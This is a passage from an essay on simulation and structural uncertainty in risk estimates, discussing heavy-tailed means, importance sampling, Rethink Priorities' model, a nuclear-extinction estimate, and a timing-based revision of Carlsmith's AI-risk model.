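Deng concludes that percentiles take more draws to estimate than means. This is true of his single quantity, whose 95th percentile needs 236,900 draws, but with two or more factors this wide, the mean takes more draws than percentiles do. So simulation is more useful for estimating percentiles, which the product of means can't provide, than for estimating the expected value, which the product of means gives exactly.

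The mean is hard to estimate by simulation because most of it comes from very few draws. With five factors, about one in every 1,100 draws accounts for half of the mean. A simulation with 1,000 draws has a 42% chance of containing none of these, in which case its estimate will average about half the true mean.

The software may understate the sampling error because it estimates the standard deviation from the same draws, and the results that contribute most to the standard deviation are even rarer than those that contribute most to the mean. Even with 1.8 million draws, it would typically report a standard error of about 3% instead of 10%.

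Some distributions have no finite mean, and for these neither method works. In a *power law*, the chance of exceeding x is (x₀/x)^α for every x above a minimum x₀. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. The analyst then has no finite mean to multiply, and her simulated average tends to keep rising as she adds draws. If α is 1.1, the mean is 11 times x₀, but the standard deviation is infinite and the √n rule fails. Halving the typical error then takes about 2,000 times as many draws. A death toll has a finite mean because it can't exceed the world's population, but the value of the far future has no obvious upper limit.

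### A model whose answer changed sign

Rethink Priorities' cost-effectiveness model compares projects in global health, animal welfare and extinction prevention. Users give each input a distribution, and the original version made 150,000 independent draws. In each run, the model also randomly determines how critical events turn out, such as whether a project against extinction succeeds, fails or backfires, and whether the catastrophe it targets would have happened without it.

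By default, the model counts only the next thousand years. When Rethink Priorities allowed a much longer future, the estimated value of some of these projects switched between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 draws to the next, and settled only after billions of draws. The team thinks the expected value can be known, but that needing so many draws shows how variable the outcomes are and how little anyone can predict about what a single project will achieve.

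One reader asked whether the model divided by something that could be zero, since only that had caused changing signs in the reader's own simulations. Derek Shiller replied that the cause was population growth. The model assumes that humanity will spread through space in all directions, and over 50,000 years a 1% difference in the growth rate can have a huge effect. A single extreme draw can therefore determine the sign of the average. If a project backfires a quarter of the time, about a quarter of the simulated means should be negative.

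Another reader guessed that such a project might have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction. In that case, the project would avert extinction in only a handful of the 150,000 runs, and the simulation would multiply the value of the future by zero in all the others.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a project changes whether humanity survives in one run out of 100,000, preventing extinction in three-quarters of those runs and causing it in the rest. In a simulation of 150,000 runs, there is a 22% chance that the project never affects survival. Even if every future had the same value, the simulated mean effect would be negative 12% of the time and exactly zero 33% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true mean would take 40 million runs. If the value of the future also varied, with a standard deviation ten times its mean, it would take 4 billion.

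The reader's solution was to simulate only the value of the future and to calculate the project's effect on survival separately. In the invented case, the project raises the chance of survival by

(75% − 25%) × 1/100,000 = 1/200,000.

Multiplying this by the simulated mean value of the future gives the expected value of the project. The same accuracy now takes 10,000 draws instead of 4 billion, as long as the chance of backfiring doesn't depend on how valuable the future would be.

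This weakens the team's interpretation. The sign changed largely because of how the model calculated the mean, so the change isn't evidence that the project's expected value is close to zero. Such a project may still do nothing in nearly every case, and nobody can know in advance whether it will be an exception.

The team simulated success and failure to show users the chance of wasting their money, which matters to people who are averse to risk. One user was surprised that an AI safety project costing over $10 billion had no effect in more than 99.6% of runs, a result the mean alone would not have shown.

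### Reducing the noise

The developers said they would let users run billions of draws and were adding direct calculations where possible. Direct calculation is usually the better remedy. If a simulation randomly samples whether an event with probability p happens, that step alone multiplies 1 + c² by 1/p. Multiplying by p instead adds no noise.

*Importance sampling* can help when no exact mean is available. The analyst deliberately draws influential values too often, then corrects for this with weights:

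1. Choose a new distribution, q, that produces the influential values more often than the original distribution, p.
2. Draw from q.
3. Multiply each result by p(x)/q(x), the ratio of the two probabilities (or densities) at the drawn value.
4. Average the weighted results.

For example, an event with a 1 in 100,000 chance could happen in half of the runs, and each of those runs would then have a weight of 1/50,000. With the five wide factors, the analyst could draw each one from a lognormal distribution with the same σ but a median equal to the factor's original mean. She would then need only about 1,060 draws for a 10% standard error, instead of 1.8 million. But a poor choice of q can make the estimate worse than one from ordinary simulation, because influential values that q seldom produces will have very large weights when they do appear.

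No sampling technique can correct for a relationship between inputs that the model omits. Rethink Priorities draws its inputs independently and warns that correlations it hasn't modelled could reverse its conclusions. For instance, projects might be more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would colonize space quickly.

Suppose a fast expansion would make the future worth 1,000 units and a slow one would make it worth 1, with equal probability. A project that affects survival has a 40% chance of backfiring on average. If this chance is the same in both worlds, the project's average effect is

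(60% − 40%) × 500.5 ≈ +100.

If the chance is 20% in the slow world and 60% in the fast one, the average is about −100, but billions of independent draws would converge on +100.

### A one in 170 billion risk

The missing link is an example of *structural uncertainty*, doubt about whether a model includes the right factors and relates them correctly. It matters especially when a model gives a very low probability. In 2024, Vasco Grilo estimated the yearly risk of human extinction from nuclear war between 2025 and 2050 at 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or about one in 170 billion.

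He began by multiplying three factors.

| Factor | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war | 1.31% | a 29% chance before 2050 on the forecasting site Metaculus |
| Chance that the world then produces too little food | 4.22% | a simulation with 1 million draws |
| Chance of extinction, given too little food | 0.0001% | the typical lifespan of a mammal species, 1 million years |

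The product is 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰. Grilo needed the simulation because its second factor is the chance of crossing a threshold. He gave distributions to the number of detonations, the share aimed mainly at non-military targets, and the soot that each kiloton of explosive power would send into the stratosphere. He used a single number for the average explosive power because it was much less uncertain. He then counted how often the soot exceeded 84 million tonnes, the level at which he thought food production would fall short. Multiplying the means of his inputs gives only about 35 million tonnes, so a point estimate would have missed the danger of a food shortage.

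Grilo's final figure is the geometric mean of this result and 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, his earlier estimate from combining 111 statistical models of past wars. If he regarded the two estimates as rival models and thought each equally likely to be right, his overall probability should be their arithmetic mean, 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 47 times higher than the geometric mean.

The third factor is the weakest. A lifespan of 1 million years implies a yearly extinction risk of one in a million for an ordinary mammal species. One reader objected that Grilo needed the risk for a species that was short of food, because nuclear war adds no risk if the risk is the same with or without it. Grilo replied that humans would be in a position similar to a typical mammal species only if they were short of food. That reply rests on a judgment about human resilience, which the lifespans of other species do little to support.

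Another commenter, Thomas, doubted that any model of something so poorly understood could justify such a low probability. He asked whether Grilo could make 170 billion predictions on independent topics and expect to be wrong only once, and how sure Grilo was that he had not missed some way for civilisation to collapse quickly.

Even a tiny doubt would be enough to change the answer. Suppose there is a 0.01% chance that Grilo has missed something that would give a nuclear war a 0.001% chance of causing extinction. With his own figure for the chance of nuclear use, this adds

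1.31% × 0.01% × 0.001% = 1.31 × 10⁻¹¹

a year, more than twice his whole estimate.

Grilo thought the objection was too general, because the human body is also complicated, yet the chance that someone will naturally grow ten metres tall is astronomically low. Thomas answered that people have data on billions of human heights and none on nuclear wars between great powers. He compared Grilo's estimate to the output of a random-digit program that prints 200 zeros. The chance of this is 10⁻²⁰⁰ if the program works properly, so a bug is a much more likely explanation.

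Grilo also cited a tournament on existential risk in which the median forecast of the superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) implied a yearly extinction risk from nuclear war of 3.57 × 10⁻⁶. For that forecast to be right, his model would have to be missing 99.9998% of the risk, which he thought would be very surprising. Thomas did not find it surprising, because when the modelled risk is extremely low, almost all of the real risk can easily come from outside the model.

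Grilo's best reply was that he had already allowed for the unknown, and that his estimate of one in a million for the third factor would otherwise have been orders of magnitude lower. He agreed that a total risk of 10⁻²⁰ would be overconfident. But his allowance covers only unknown ways in which a food shortage could lead to extinction. It doesn't cover routes that bypass the shortage, such as the release of hidden stocks of biological weapons in an all-out war, or mistakes elsewhere in the calculation.

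### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this kind of doubt. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound, and write ¬A for "not A". Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A).

A risk report provides only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is. The total is

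10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

a thousand times the report's estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a more precise calculation of the first would make no practical difference.

The same formula applies to Grilo's estimate. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that his argument is flawed, and the superforecasters' figure is right in that case, the yearly risk becomes 3.6 × 10⁻⁹, which is 600 times his estimate but only a thousandth of theirs. This is a strong reason not to bet at odds of 1 in 170 billion, but it doesn't show that the superforecasters are right.

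Ord and colleagues cite studies of published research as evidence of how often arguments fail. One study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Serious flaws must be more common, since many never lead to a retraction. Another study found errors in about 11% of a sample of statistical results from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, although many were rounding or copying mistakes.

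They divide the ways an argument can fail into three parts. The theory may be inadequate (T is the statement that it is adequate), the model built from it may be inadequate (M), or the calculation may contain a mistake (C). If calculation errors are independent of the other two,

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because his theory left out heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the bomb produced 15. A simulation based on their model would have reproduced the error however many draws they made.

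Some people feared that collisions at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York might create *strange matter*, a hypothetical form of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A safety analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%.

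The safety case relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. This was a flaw, because nobody would be alive to observe a world where they had. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed it after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected argument put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year, so the flaw had not hidden a large danger, but it shows that experts can miss an important gap in an argument about the survival of the planet.

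*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises the same problem for courts deciding whether an experiment is safe. It cites the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who has spoken of accelerator risks below 10⁻⁴⁰. With even a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, that figure is a good guide to the total risk only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below about 10⁻³⁷, and nobody could estimate that chance so precisely.

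Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, doubt about an argument could just as well lower a risk estimate as raise it. But an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. For a moderate risk, the correction for this doubt is small, and for a risk close to 100% it lowers the estimate.

A second, independent argument can reduce the doubt. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Two models that share data or physics provide less protection. Repeating one simulation with new random numbers does not protect against structural errors.

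The formula also applies to the paper that proposes it. Even if there is a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% raises the one in a billion estimate to

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷.

### Adding time to a model of AI risk

For larger risks, analysts can sometimes test a structural assumption by changing it. Alex Bates did this in a second essay on AI risk, arguing that researchers spent too much effort on the numbers in Joseph Carlsmith's model and too little on its structure. In that model, a catastrophe follows if every step goes the wrong way, but the model doesn't include the possibility that something else might happen first.

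Bates's alternative is a race between three outcomes: a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, a solution to the problem of aligning AI with human intentions, and a catastrophe unrelated to AI. Each run draws dates for the AI catastrophe and for alignment from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk, while the risks of unrelated catastrophes come from published estimates. Whichever outcome comes first is the result of that run. To isolate the effect of timing, Bates kept the probability of every step fixed at its mean. The risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

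About a fifth of the responses put alignment before the catastrophe, even though the median date was 2060 for alignment and between 2054 and 2057 for a catastrophe. A calculation using only the median dates would have missed this possibility, because it would put alignment slightly too late. The order of two uncertain dates depends on their whole distributions, so simulation is a natural way to estimate it.

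Once Bates had run the simulation, however, Carlsmith's model could include its effect on the AI risk by multiplying by one extra factor, the chance of about 68% that nothing else happens before the catastrophe. Wider distributions for the original steps would not have revealed that this factor was missing.

Part of the fall of about a third is probability that moved to other disasters, such as a global dictatorship. The fall may also be too large, because respondents who gave a probability of catastrophe may already have allowed for the chance that researchers would solve alignment in time. If so, modelling the race counts that chance twice. Bates also treated alignment as a single event that removes all the risk, but acknowledged that progress might come in several stages. A rough version of the model that allowed for an earlier, partial solution gave an even lower estimate of the risk.

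Bates mentions a more basic objection from Nate Soares, who thinks Carlsmith's structure makes catastrophe look like a narrow target. Perhaps catastrophe is the default, and several things have to go right to prevent it. Suppose there are six independent steps, each with a mean probability of 60%. If catastrophe requires all six, its probability is 4.7%. If survival requires all six, the probability of catastrophe is 95.3%. Wider distributions with the same means would change neither figure. An analyst who can't decide between the two structures has to weight both, and moving 10 percentage points of weight from one to the other changes her answer by about 9 points.
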